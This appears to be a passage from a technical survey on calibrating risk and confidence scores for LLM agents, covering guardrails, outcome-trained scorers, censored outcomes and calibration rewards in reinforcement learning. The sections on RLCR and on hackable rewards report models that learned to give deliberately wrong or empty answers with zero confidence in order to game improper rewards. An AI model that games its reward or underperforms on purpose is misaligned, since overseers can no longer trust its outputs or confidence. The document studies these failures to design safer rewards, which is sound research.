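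Jin and colleagues trained four models on general instructions and tested their confidence on multiple-choice exams. CALM lowered ECE for all four, for example from 0.178 to 0.105 for Llama-3.1 and from 0.335 to 0.082 for Mistral-7B. A temperature fitted on the other domain raised ECE for two of the four, including Llama-3.1, whose ECE rose to 0.251. But CALM also cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%, so it lacks the main advantage of correcting scores after training, which is that the model's behavior stays the same. Its outer objective also suits rare harms poorly, because spreading out a two-way prediction moves it towards 0.5, while a well-calibrated score for most agent actions would be close to 0.

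When the calibration questions came from the same exams as the test questions, ordinary temperature scaling beat CALM on all four models. For Llama-3.1, its ECE was 0.022, compared with 0.175 for CALM. A developer who can label enough of an agent's own actions would therefore do better starting with temperature scaling.

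## The case for training a scorer on recorded outcomes

People who favor training on outcomes argue that remapping a score cannot add information that the model never extracted. Suppose an agent is about to upload a customer archive to a storage folder, and a listing it read six steps earlier shows that anyone on the internet can open that folder. If the model gives this upload the same raw score as one to a private folder, remapping cannot separate the two. A scorer trained on labeled actions from finished runs could learn that uploads to public folders often end in leaks, and score them higher.

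Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) prove a general version of this argument in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. Under a proper scoring rule, the lowest achievable expected penalty never rises when a scorer is given more of the run. This result applies to the best possible scorer, but a scorer with many inputs that is trained on few recorded runs can fit chance patterns in them and do worse than a correction with two constants.

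### Turning runs into training cases

The basic recipe has five steps.

1. Run the agent on many tasks and record everything it observes and does. Follow each run up to the chosen time horizon and note whether the named harm occurred.
2. Cut each run into prefixes. Each prefix ends with an action that the agent has proposed but not yet carried out, because this is what the scorer will see in use. A run of 20 actions gives 20 prefixes.
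3. Label a prefix 1 if the harm followed and 0 if it did not. Discard any prefix that comes after the harm.
4. Train a model to turn each prefix into a probability, with log loss or the Brier score as the penalty.
5. Test the model on new runs. All prefixes of one run must go on the same side of the split, because they share an ending.

The training data does not need to include true probabilities, because both penalties are proper scoring rules. They are lowest when the model's answer for a group of prefixes it cannot tell apart equals the share of them that lead to harm. If the model cannot tell 200 prefixes apart and six of them lead to harm, the best answer for all 200 is 0.03. A model that can pick out the uploads to public folders can score them separately and lower its penalty further.

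The penalty has to apply to each prefix separately. Raghu and colleagues show that if a developer averages the forecasts of a run and scores only the average, training rewards exaggeration. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 after the first step and moves to 0.7 or 0.3 after the second. An honest forecaster's average is 0.6 or 0.4, which misses the final chance by 0.1 either way. Reporting 0.9 or 0.1 at the second step brings the average to exactly 0.7 or 0.3 and earns a better Brier score.

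The labels in step 3 cover the rest of the run. If an agent lists a folder's contents and then deletes the folder, both prefixes get a 1, although only the deletion did damage. These labels are right for a score that covers the whole run, but if the score covers only the next action, someone has to mark the action that caused the harm.

### One observed ending or many sampled ones

A finished run gives only one ending for each prefix, so if the true risk at some point is 0.25, the label will still be 0 or 1. The alternative is to restart the agent from that point many times and use the share of runs that end in harm as the label. With 16 restarts, the standard error of the label in this example falls from 0.43 to 0.11.

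Averaging the outcomes of several endings into one label doesn't change what the scorer learns in the long run. The log loss against a label of 4/16 equals the average log loss over twelve cases labeled 0 and four labeled 1, so both kinds of label lead to the same probability. A developer who can collect 16,000 endings could sample 16 for each of 1,000 prefixes, or take one from each of 16,000 separate runs. The separate runs cover far more situations and will usually make the better training set. Sampling several endings per prefix is more valuable for testing, because it shows how far the score for an individual prefix is from the true probability.

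ProbGuard, which Huang and colleagues built to stop a chatbot partway through an unsafe reply, is the most thorough example of averaging outcomes over several continuations of the same text. It predicts unsafe text, not harm from an agent's actions. The training data start from 3,000 harmful prompts. A language model wrote the first 5 to 15 tokens of a reply and then 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens each. A judge model, CalibEval, marked each finished reply as safe or unsafe. ProbGuard is a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B that reads the prompt and, for each position in the reply so far, the 50 most probable tokens with their probabilities.

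The table shows its Brier score and ECE after ten tokens, for three models and three sets of prompts.

| Model writing the reply | PKU | WildGuard | SEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.014 / 0.025 | 0.022 / 0.026 | 0.056 / 0.054 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.023 / 0.028 | 0.033 / 0.047 | 0.069 / 0.099 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.004 / 0.007 | 0.012 / 0.013 | 0.027 / 0.035 |

ProbGuard averages 0.029 and 0.037, compared with 0.142 and 0.131 for the best of the 13 rival methods, a version of Qwen3Guard that checks replies as they appear. ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations and the lowest ECE in eight.

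Many competing methods score the text written so far rather than predict how the reply will end. The training labels probably account for most of ProbGuard's lead. A version that used only the words, without the probabilities of other tokens, did almost as well. On the PKU prompts with Qwen3-8B, its Brier score was 0.016, compared with 0.014 for the full version, and its ECE was slightly better (0.018 compared with 0.025).

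These Brier scores look better than they would against ordinary yes-or-no outcomes. Huang and colleagues compared labels from 16 continuations with labels from 128 and found a typical difference of 0.071. This implies that a perfect forecaster would get a Brier score of about 0.006 against the 16-sample labels but about 0.09 against the outcomes of single continuations, which are much noisier. After subtracting the label noise, ProbGuard's score of 0.014 on the same prompts corresponds to a typical error of about nine percentage points, which is good but less impressive than the score looks.

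The labels also contain the judge's mistakes. Against a dataset's own annotations, CalibEval caught 94.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe ones. If those error rates held for every prefix, one with a true risk of 0.02 would get an average label of 0.076. Such errors matter little when the prompts are harmful and many replies are unsafe, but for rare harms most of the unsafe labels would be wrong. ProbGuard's test results cannot reveal the problem, because the same judge produced the test labels. Other judges would have produced very different labels. GPT-5, for example, flagged 41% of the replies annotated as safe in the dataset.

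### Signals from the whole run and from inside the model

Sampling 16 endings for every step of an agent's run takes a lot of compute, so most work on agents uses one outcome per case and looks for better inputs. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a method by Zhang, Xiong and Wu, predicts whether an agent's run succeeded at its task. It records the probability of every token the agent wrote and computes 48 features from them. These features describe how confidence changes from step to step, how unstable it is within a step, the first and last steps, and the length of the run. A logistic regression, the same kind of model as Platt scaling but with 48 inputs, turns the features into a probability. One version drops features that add little.

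The researchers chose a simple model because agent runs are costly to collect. With 100 to 400 runs of one question-answering benchmark, the simple model had a lower average error than neural networks and other flexible models, and its results varied much less between samples.

The method was tested on eight benchmarks, mostly of questions that an agent answers using tools. A second model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human experts 90% to 95% of the time. The table compares the smaller version of the method with the agent's average token probability in its last step, before and after temperature scaling.

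| Benchmark | ECE: last step | ECE: with temperature | ECE: whole run | AUROC: last step | AUROC: whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.101 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.699 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.424 | 0.139 | 0.102 | 0.614 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard questions) | 0.686 | 0.436 | 0.031 | 0.604 | 0.644 |

The real but moderate improvement in AUROC is the best evidence for training a scorer on recorded outcomes, since temperature scaling does little or nothing to improve the ranking. The large drop in ECE on HLE is weaker evidence than it seems, because agents rarely succeed on that benchmark and temperature scaling can lower a high score only as far as 0.5. If 7% of runs succeeded, a scorer that always output 0.5 would have an ECE of 0.43. The logistic regression can lower scores further because it also fits a constant shift, but so does Platt scaling, which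 the comparison does not include.

The method is of limited use for predicting harm because it scores a run only after the run has finished, when any damage is done. The same features could in principle describe an unfinished run, but they all come from the agent's token probabilities or the length of what it wrote, and none describes the tool, its arguments or the files at risk. An agent that deletes the wrong folder with complete confidence would therefore look like one that deletes the right folder.

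*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) uses additional signals from inside the model to estimate, before a tool call runs, the probability that the call is correct. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, usually about thirty, and produces its output from the last one. The method, MICE, decodes a draft of the tool call from every earlier layer and measures how similar each draft is to the final version. The idea is that a call that took shape gradually deserves more trust than one that changed sharply in the last few layers. A small classifier combines these similarities with the model's raw confidence in the call.

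To test whether the extra signals lead to better decisions, Subramani and colleagues defined a measure called expected tool-calling utility. A correct call earns 1 point, holding back earns 0, and a wrong call costs c points. Making a call with a probability p of being correct earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so the agent should go ahead only if

p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 0.1 when c is 1/9, 0.5 when c is 1 and 0.9 when c is 9. The table shows results for Llama3-8B on 750 test requests. The baselines are two ordinary recalibration methods, one that bins the raw confidence and one that smooths it. The calibration error is a version of ECE that uses smoothing instead of bins.

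| Estimator | Calibration error | Utility, c = 1/9 | Utility, c = 1 | Utility, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.184 | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| Binned recalibration | 0.041 | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0 |
| Smoothed recalibration | 0.039 | 0.356 | 0.027 | 0 |
| MICE, random forest | 0.040 | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 |

The three corrected scores are about equally well calibrated but differ in usefulness. When a wrong call loses 9 points, ordinary recalibration gains no points. It prevents the heavy losses of the raw scores but leaves almost no calls worth making above the 0.9 threshold. MICE identifies a few safe calls. This result shows most clearly that recalibration can correct a score's scale and still leave out important information.

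The gain is small in absolute terms. The results at c = 1/9 imply that about 42% of the calls were correct, so a perfect scorer would reach 0.42 at every level of risk, while MICE reaches 0.024 at the highest. The gain also depends on the classifier, since raw confidence alone did about as well as all the signals together when logistic regression replaced the random forest.

A call is correct in these tests if it exactly matches a reference call, but a correct call can still do damage, as can a successful run.

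### Training the model to state a better number

A developer can also train the language model itself to write better probabilities. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, did this for a model's confidence that its answer to a question is right. The model writes an answer and then a confidence from 0 to 100. At that point it assigns a probability qᵢ to each number i it could write. With N = 100 and y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training loss is

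loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/N)²

This loss is the average Brier score the model would get if it drew a number from its own distribution. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the true chance of being right. Suppose that chance is 0.3. A model that always writes 30 has an expected loss of 0.21. A model that writes 10 half the time and 50 the other half has an expected loss of 0.25, even though its average is also 30, because the loss penalizes spread as well as error.

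Training needs only one observed outcome per question, and these outcomes can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions in four minutes on four graphics processors, then tested on five sets of questions. Average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B. Average AUROC rose for all three models, for example from 0.592 to 0.674 for Llama.

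The comparison leaves out ordinary recalibration of the stated probabilities, on the grounds that existing methods do not apply to them directly. But Raghu and colleagues applied Platt scaling to an agent's stated probabilities without difficulty, so it is unclear how much of the drop in ECE needed training, though the rise in AUROC did need new information.

Most of that information was already in the model. Li and colleagues also froze Llama and trained only a single added layer that reads its final internal state. The better version of this layer reached an average ECE of 0.131 and an AUROC of 0.656, achieving about four-fifths of the improvement from training the whole model. This may be the better choice for an agent because it leaves the agent's behavior unchanged, whereas full training lowered Llama's accuracy from 36.2% to 33.2% on one set of questions and from 71.1% to 66.8% on another.

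The same training works for a model that checks another model's work. After training, Llama's confidence scores for GPT-4o's answers were better calibrated than GPT-4o's own, with an average ECE of 0.097 instead of 0.164. They were only slightly better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.628 instead of 0.595.

### Labels that do not come from outcomes

Recorded harms are scarce, so some developers train on substitutes, such as the opinions of a stronger model. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail for agents that operate a computer. Before each action, a language model predicts its immediate and later consequences and lists the safety policies it would violate. To reduce the compute this takes, they trained SafePred-8B by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to reproduce about 1,500 such predictions written by stronger models, such as Gemini-2.5-Pro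 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

This training rewards SafePred-8B for agreeing with the stronger models, regardless of what happens after the action. If those models rate editing the system's Python installation as harmless, SafePred-8B learns to do the same, however many installations the edit broke in the recorded runs. Its score also isn't a probability, because a fixed rule computes it from the list of violated policies.

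The evidence for the small model is also weak. An agent with SafePred-8B as its guardrail complied with the safety policies on 94% of tasks in OS-Harm, a benchmark of computer tasks, compared with 87% without a guardrail. But the agent reached 92% and 93% with untuned Qwen3 models as guardrails, and the predictions used to train SafePred-8B also came from OS-Harm.

DreamGuard uses a formula to fill in the labels. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, started from recorded runs in which a language model and two human reviewers had marked the first hazardous action. That action gets the label 1. An action d steps earlier, within a fixed window, gets

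label = exp(−(d − 1) / ρ)

where ρ sets how quickly the label fades. All actions in safe runs get 0. A small recurrent network carries a fixed-size summary of the run from step to step, which the paper calls a latent state. From this summary and the proposed action, the network predicts the next state and computes two scores, one for an immediate hazard and one for risk that is building up. Because it never rereads the whole run, a check takes 25 milliseconds on average.

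The second score is a discounted probability. Suppose a prefix has an even chance of leading to a hazard three steps later, and otherwise leads to none. With ρ = 2, the label is 0.37 in half of the cases and 0 in the rest, so the best score under log loss is 0.18, although the chance of harm is 0.5. DreamGuard still warned early on SafetyDrift, a benchmark of risks that build up over several steps. It stepped in before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised a false alarm in 3.7% of safe ones. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 runs of each kind. In the paper, calling DreamGuard's decisions "calibrated" means that the alarm thresholds were set using safe runs.

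| Scorer | What it predicts | Source of the labels | Main measures of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | Unsafe reply | Judge model, 16 endings | Brier score, ECE |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | Task success | Judge model, one ending | Brier score, ECE, AUROC |
| MICE | Correct tool call | Reference calls | Smoothed ECE, utility |
| ConfTuner | Correct answer | Reference answers, sometimes through a judge model | ECE, AUROC |
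| SafePred | Policy violations | Stronger models | Accuracy, false positives |
| DreamGuard | Hazard now or soon | Marked actions and a formula | Detection rate, false positives, timing |

The measures for SafePred and DreamGuard do not assess calibration. None of the four scorers with calibration results predicts whether an agent's action will cause harm.

### Too few harms to learn from

The successful scorers were trained on plenty of both outcomes. MICE's random forest did better than ordinary recalibration once it had about 300 training examples, while smoothed recalibration did better with 150 or fewer. About 42% of the examples were correct calls, so 300 contain roughly 125 of the less common outcome. If 2% of an agent's actions cause harm, a developer would have to label more than 6,000 actions to collect 125 harmful ones. Holistic Trajectory Calibration worked with 400 runs, but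 if 2% of runs were harmful, 400 would include only about eight harmful ones, far too few to fit 48 features.

Sampling many endings is of limited help when harm is rare. If a prefix has a true risk of 0.02, 16 restarts from it will all end without harm about 72% of the time. Estimating that risk with a standard error of half a percentage point would take nearly 800 restarts.

Developers can instead collect harms on purpose. They can give the agent dangerous tasks, plant malicious instructions on the pages it reads, or keep every harmful run and only a fraction of the harmless ones. ProbGuard's reliance on harmful prompts is an extreme version of this. Collecting harms this way gives the scorer more to learn from, but its scores then reflect the artificial base rate, and the developer has to adjust them to the real rate before use. Staged harms may also differ from accidental ones.

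### Endings that nobody sees

Deployed agents often have a gate that blocks risky actions, and no one can observe what a blocked action would have done. The runs that would be most informative about harm are therefore the most likely to lack a recorded outcome, and statisticians call such records censored.

Suppose a developer labels every blocked action 0, because no harm occurred. Raghu and colleagues prove what a scorer learns from labels like this. For a forecast of task success, it learns the probability that the run succeeds and that someone observes the success. The same mathematics applies to harm:

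learned score = P(harm) − P(harm would occur, but the ending is missing)

If a type of action has a true risk of 0.3 and a gate blocks 80% of these actions regardless of how they would end, the learned score is 0.06, because only the 20% that run can cause recorded harm. The more of these actions the gate blocks, the safer they look in its records. If a developer retrained the scorer on those records and used it to control the gate, the gate would start letting the same actions through.

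Leaving blocked actions out of the data can fail too. Suppose 100 actions look identical to the scorer, and 30 of them would cause harm. A human reviewer who knows more about the situation blocks 25 of the harmful ones. Five of the remaining 75 cause harm, so the scorer learns a risk of 0.07 instead of 0.30.

Raghu and colleagues propose a better treatment for runs that stop early. A run that finished gets the usual score S(p, y) for each forecast p and outcome y. For a run that stopped, they replace the missing outcome with a weighted average:

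q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

Here q is the probability of the outcome, given everything that happened before the stop. If q is correct, this score is strictly proper for the forecasts made up to that point. An estimate of q also works, as long as it is right on average given the history at each forecast. The estimate can come from sampled endings, so restarts are useful here too. A developer could copy a blocked run into an isolated environment, let the action go ahead there many times, and use the share of harmful endings as the label.

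The proof requires that the reason for stopping a run gives no further information about how it would have ended. A fixed step limit meets this condition, but Raghu and colleagues say that a monitor violates it by stopping runs that look likely to fail.

They also tried a cruder version on forecasts of task success in WebShop, a simulated online store. They excluded 192 of the 500 runs because the agent's malformed output had cut them short, which is probably correlated with failure. Of the other 308, 163 finished and 145 hit the step limit. The unfinished runs were three times as long on average, which suggests harder tasks, yet the agent's stated confidence was almost the same in both groups. On finished runs alone, the recalibrated forecasts had an average logarithmic score of −0.816. Counting every unfinished run as a failure raised it to −0.657.

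The forecasts had not improved. They were mostly low, so they matched the assumption that the unfinished runs would fail. Another set of forecasts, which averaged above 0.5, lost 2.07 points under the same assumption. Setting q to 0 is at least pessimistic when the predicted outcome is success, but when it is harm, the same setting assumes that every unfinished run would have ended harmlessly.

For stops that depend on risk, Raghu and colleagues point to methods that weight the observed outcomes. If a gate lets through one in 20 of the actions it would normally block, chosen at random, each of their outcomes can count 20 times in training to stand in for the 19 that were blocked. Doubly robust methods add a model of the missing outcomes and give the right answer if either the weights or the model is correct. Weighting fails when a gate blocks every action above its threshold, because those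 actions have no outcomes to weight. Few operators would let an agent delete a real database one time in 20 to collect data, so for severe harms the missing outcomes will have to come from copies and simulations.

Outcomes can also go unrecorded when no gate is involved. For example, an agent may delete a file that the user doesn't miss until three months later. A developer who labeled that run harmless after a week will have trained the scorer on a wrong label.

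## The case for rewarding calibrated forecasts during reinforcement learning

A scorer trained on recorded runs does not change the agent's own behavior. Supporters of calibration rewards want to change that behavior because they think ordinary training causes much of the overconfidence. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. The score also ignores stated confidence, so a model receives no penalty for calling every guess certain. Supporters therefore argue that developers who want honest probabilities have to reward them during reinforcement learning.

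In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. But nearly all of its stated confidences were above 0.9, and their AUROC was 0.50, which means they were no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

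### The RLCR reward

The solution that Damani and colleagues propose is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = y − (q − y)²

At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so

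expected reward = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so honest reporting earns the most on average. An honest model earns p² on average, which grows with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model reports 0.6, and 0.20 if it reports 1.

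The reward for correctness is essential. Without it, a model that reports its true probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and an answer that is certain to be wrong is much easier to produce. When Damani and colleagues took an already accurate model and trained all of its output on the Brier term alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

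A logarithmic penalty can cause the same failure even with a payment for correctness. The honest expected reward becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Cheating pays whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger payment for correctness lowers this cutoff but can't remove it. If S(q, y) is the penalty and λ is the payment, the model always gains from a better answer only if

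S(q, 1) − S(q, 0) ≤ λ for every q

For the Brier penalty the left side is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic penalty it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero.

Damani and colleagues built a guessing game to test this. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the Brier penalty, it made valid guesses and was right 34.4% of the time. With the logarithmic penalty, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but useless. This didn't happen on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% with the logarithmic penalty and 62.1% with the Brier penalty.

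### Results in and out of domain

The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a separate classifier. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. All the scores concern the correctness of answers, not harm. The out-of-domain results are averages over six other question sets for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

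| Training set and method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, out of domain | AUROC, out of domain | ECE, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: ordinary | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: ordinary + classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: ordinary | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
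| Mathematics: ordinary + classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

On familiar questions, the classifier does about as well as RLCR, and it ranks mathematics answers better. RLCR does better on unfamiliar questions, where an agent's forecasts matter most, but its ECE there is still above 0.2, which is too large for decisions that depend on small probabilities.

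The reward accounts for most of the improvement. Asking the ordinary HotpotQA model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis.

The comparison omits Platt scaling of the ordinary model's answer-token probabilities, which would require no new training of the model. On HotpotQA, the average probability of those tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than RLCR's 0.69, but an ECE of 0.36. Platt scaling might have removed most of that calibration error. RLCR would probably still have done better on unfamiliar questions, because the AUROC of the token probabilities fell to 0.60 there.

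In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) reran RLCR on mathematics with three models and found a clearer loss of accuracy. On familiar problems, RLCR had lower accuracy than ordinary training by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for a Llama model. RLCR still improved calibration on unfamiliar questions, lowering ECE from 0.48 to 0.22, from 0.50 to 0.20 and from 0.53 to 0.28 for the same three models. The proof that calibration does not reduce accuracy applies to the best possible model, which training may not find.

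Lee and Lee also ask the model for its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, their reward penalizes the gap between this and the model's confidence in the answer. When the answer is wrong, it penalizes any confidence in the reasoning. This lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on unfamiliar questions to 0.16, from 0.20 with RLCR. But the reward is no longer proper. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with an even chance of being right earns the most by reporting 0.4 confidence in its answer, not 0.5. This downward bias helps when a model is overconfident about success, but in a harm score it would understate the danger.

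### Averaging over risk thresholds

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same reward in a second way, starting from a user who wants an answer only if the model is at least t confident. As in the MICE tests, a correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). Answering and declining therefore have the same expected score when p, the probability that the answer is correct, equals t.

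Wu and colleagues first put a random t in each prompt and trained the model on this reward. The model's behavior barely changed with t, and it declined too often even when t was 0 and mistakes carried no penalty.

They then had the model state its confidence q and let a program decide for every t at once, answering when q is at least t and declining otherwise. To keep the penalties finite, they rescaled the payments to 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining, which leaves the break-even point at t. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average reward for a correct answer is

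∫₀^q 1 dt + ∫_q^1 (2t − 1) dt = q + (q − q²) = 2q − q²

For a wrong answer, the first integral becomes −q and the total is −q². These totals are exactly the RLCR rewards, since 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q². RLCR therefore rewards a model according to how well its confidence would serve users whose risk thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Spreading weight evenly across thresholds works poorly for harm forecasts. In the earlier cost example, a human check was worthwhile above a risk of 0.005, but an even spread puts only 1% of the weight on thresholds below 0.01. A forecaster that reports 0.001 when the true risk is 0.02 loses less than 0.0004 per action on average for the error, so training does little to correct it.

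Wu and colleagues also derive a reward from thresholds t with density proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), cut off near 0 and 1. This gives about as much weight to thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01 as to those between 0.01 and 0.1. The reward is a bounded version of the logarithmic score and would be a more sensible starting point for rare harms.

Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when the model could decline to answer, averaged over all thresholds. On hard competition problems, the gain was 0.806 on a log scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. Each model's gain is relative to its own results when it answers everything, so a weak model with many errors to withhold has more room to improve. On factual questions outside its training, the small model's calibration error was similar to those of Grok-4 and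 Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

### Which rewards a model can exploit

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a general test for whether a reward encourages deliberate wrong answers. The reward is f(q) for a correct answer with confidence q and g(q) for a wrong one. They call a reward hackable if a model can raise its expected reward by lowering its chance of being right, for instance by mixing in gibberish and reporting a correspondingly lower confidence.

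An honest model with a chance p of being right earns

E(p) = p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p)

Under a proper reward, the slope of E(p) is f(p) − g(p). As confidence grows, f never falls and g never rises, so the slope is smallest at zero. A developer therefore only needs to check that f(0) ≥ g(0), so that at zero confidence the reward for a correct answer is at least as high as for a wrong one. RLCR just meets this condition, since both values are 0. Doubling its Brier penalty lowers f(0) to −1, and a model with less than an even chance of being right then earns more reward on average by answering wrongly on purpose.

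Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each reward. The table shows the model's accuracy on easy and hard questions from a modified HotpotQA, where some questions lack the passages needed to answer them.

| Reward | f(q), correct | g(q), wrong | Passes? | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | Weakly | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | Yes | 63.2% | 20.3% |
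| Brier–log hybrid | q | q + ln(1 − q) | Yes | 61.1% | 19.2% |
| Small log penalty, k = 1/ln 202 | 1 + k ln q | k ln(1 − q) | Only for q above 1/203 | 62.7% | 20.9% |
| Double Brier penalty | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | No | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Full log penalty | 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | No | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | −(1 − q)² | −q² | No | 0% | 0% |

The correctness-only reward passes only weakly because it never rewards a wrong answer but also gives no reason to report one confidence over another. With the double Brier penalty, the model lost about 15% of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, which is consistent with it giving up on questions where it predicts a low chance of success. This pattern would be easy to miss because overall accuracy could still rise during training.

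The test predicts a reward's incentives better than its results. The double penalty did almost no damage on one mathematics set but reduced accuracy to about zero on another. There, the hybrid reward lost about 20 points on easy problems, even though it passed the test.

A developer could make the small log penalty safe by limiting scores to between 1/203 and 202/203. The lower limit is about 0.0049, almost exactly the threshold for a check in the earlier example, so the harm score couldn't distinguish among most of the actions safe enough to skip the check.

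A proper reward can also fail because of the training algorithm. Most of these experiments use GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each attempt's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to forecast chance outcomes and found that this division made them highly overconfident, while two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, left them well calibrated.

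In a group of similar forecasts near q that share one outcome, training on the Brier score raises the forecasts in proportion to 1 − q when the event happens and lowers them in proportion to q when it doesn't. These changes balance when q equals p, the event's true probability. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes both changes the same size, so the forecast drifts toward the more common outcome until it reaches 0 or 1. A 2% risk of harm would end up with a score near 0. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both leave out the division.

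### Forecasting failure at every step

An agent needs forecasts during a run, not just a confidence in its final answer. Some researchers have applied calibration rewards to the answers of agents that search the web. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, goes further and rewards a forecast at every step. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, writes an action and then a number c, its chance of eventually completing the task. When the run ends, its outcome Y, 1 for success and 0 for failure, becomes the label for every step:

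step reward = 1 − (c − Y)² + 0.1 × spread term + 0.2 if the number is readable

The spread term discourages the agent from giving the same extreme number everywhere. In live training, the agent attempts each task six times. The training signal for each step is the sum of the run's success relative to the average of the six attempts and the step's reward relative to the average step reward.

Hathidara first trained on recorded runs from three text environments. The AUROC of the stated probabilities rose from 0.517 to 0.681 in ALFWorld (household tasks), from 0.578 to 0.722 in TextWorld (text adventures) and from 0.462 to 0.850 in WebShop (purchases), though the WebShop figures rest on only about 20 successes. Outcomes were fairly easy to predict from how far the run had gone. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, in the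 same order. After adjusting for those two factors, the trained agent's AUROC was 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, compared with roughly 0.5 before training.

Replacing the Brier term with each of five other formulas made no clear difference to AUROC in WebShop. One was the absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule, so this result doesn't show whether the forecasts were calibrated.

In the main test, the agent acted in ALFWorld while it trained. Four versions of the reward lowered ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Hathidara points out that much of the drop in ECE comes from learning the base rate. Failed runs last longer, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful runs. The agent's average forecast was 0.475 before training and between 0.082 and 0.163 after.

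The Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. But 4.6% to 5.7% of steps came from successful runs, depending on the agent, and a constant forecast at those rates would also score between 0.044 and 0.054. Over whole runs, then, the trained forecasts were hardly better than repeating the base rate. In the first three steps they were slightly better than a constant forecast, scoring 0.137 to 0.157 compared with 0.151 to 0.162.

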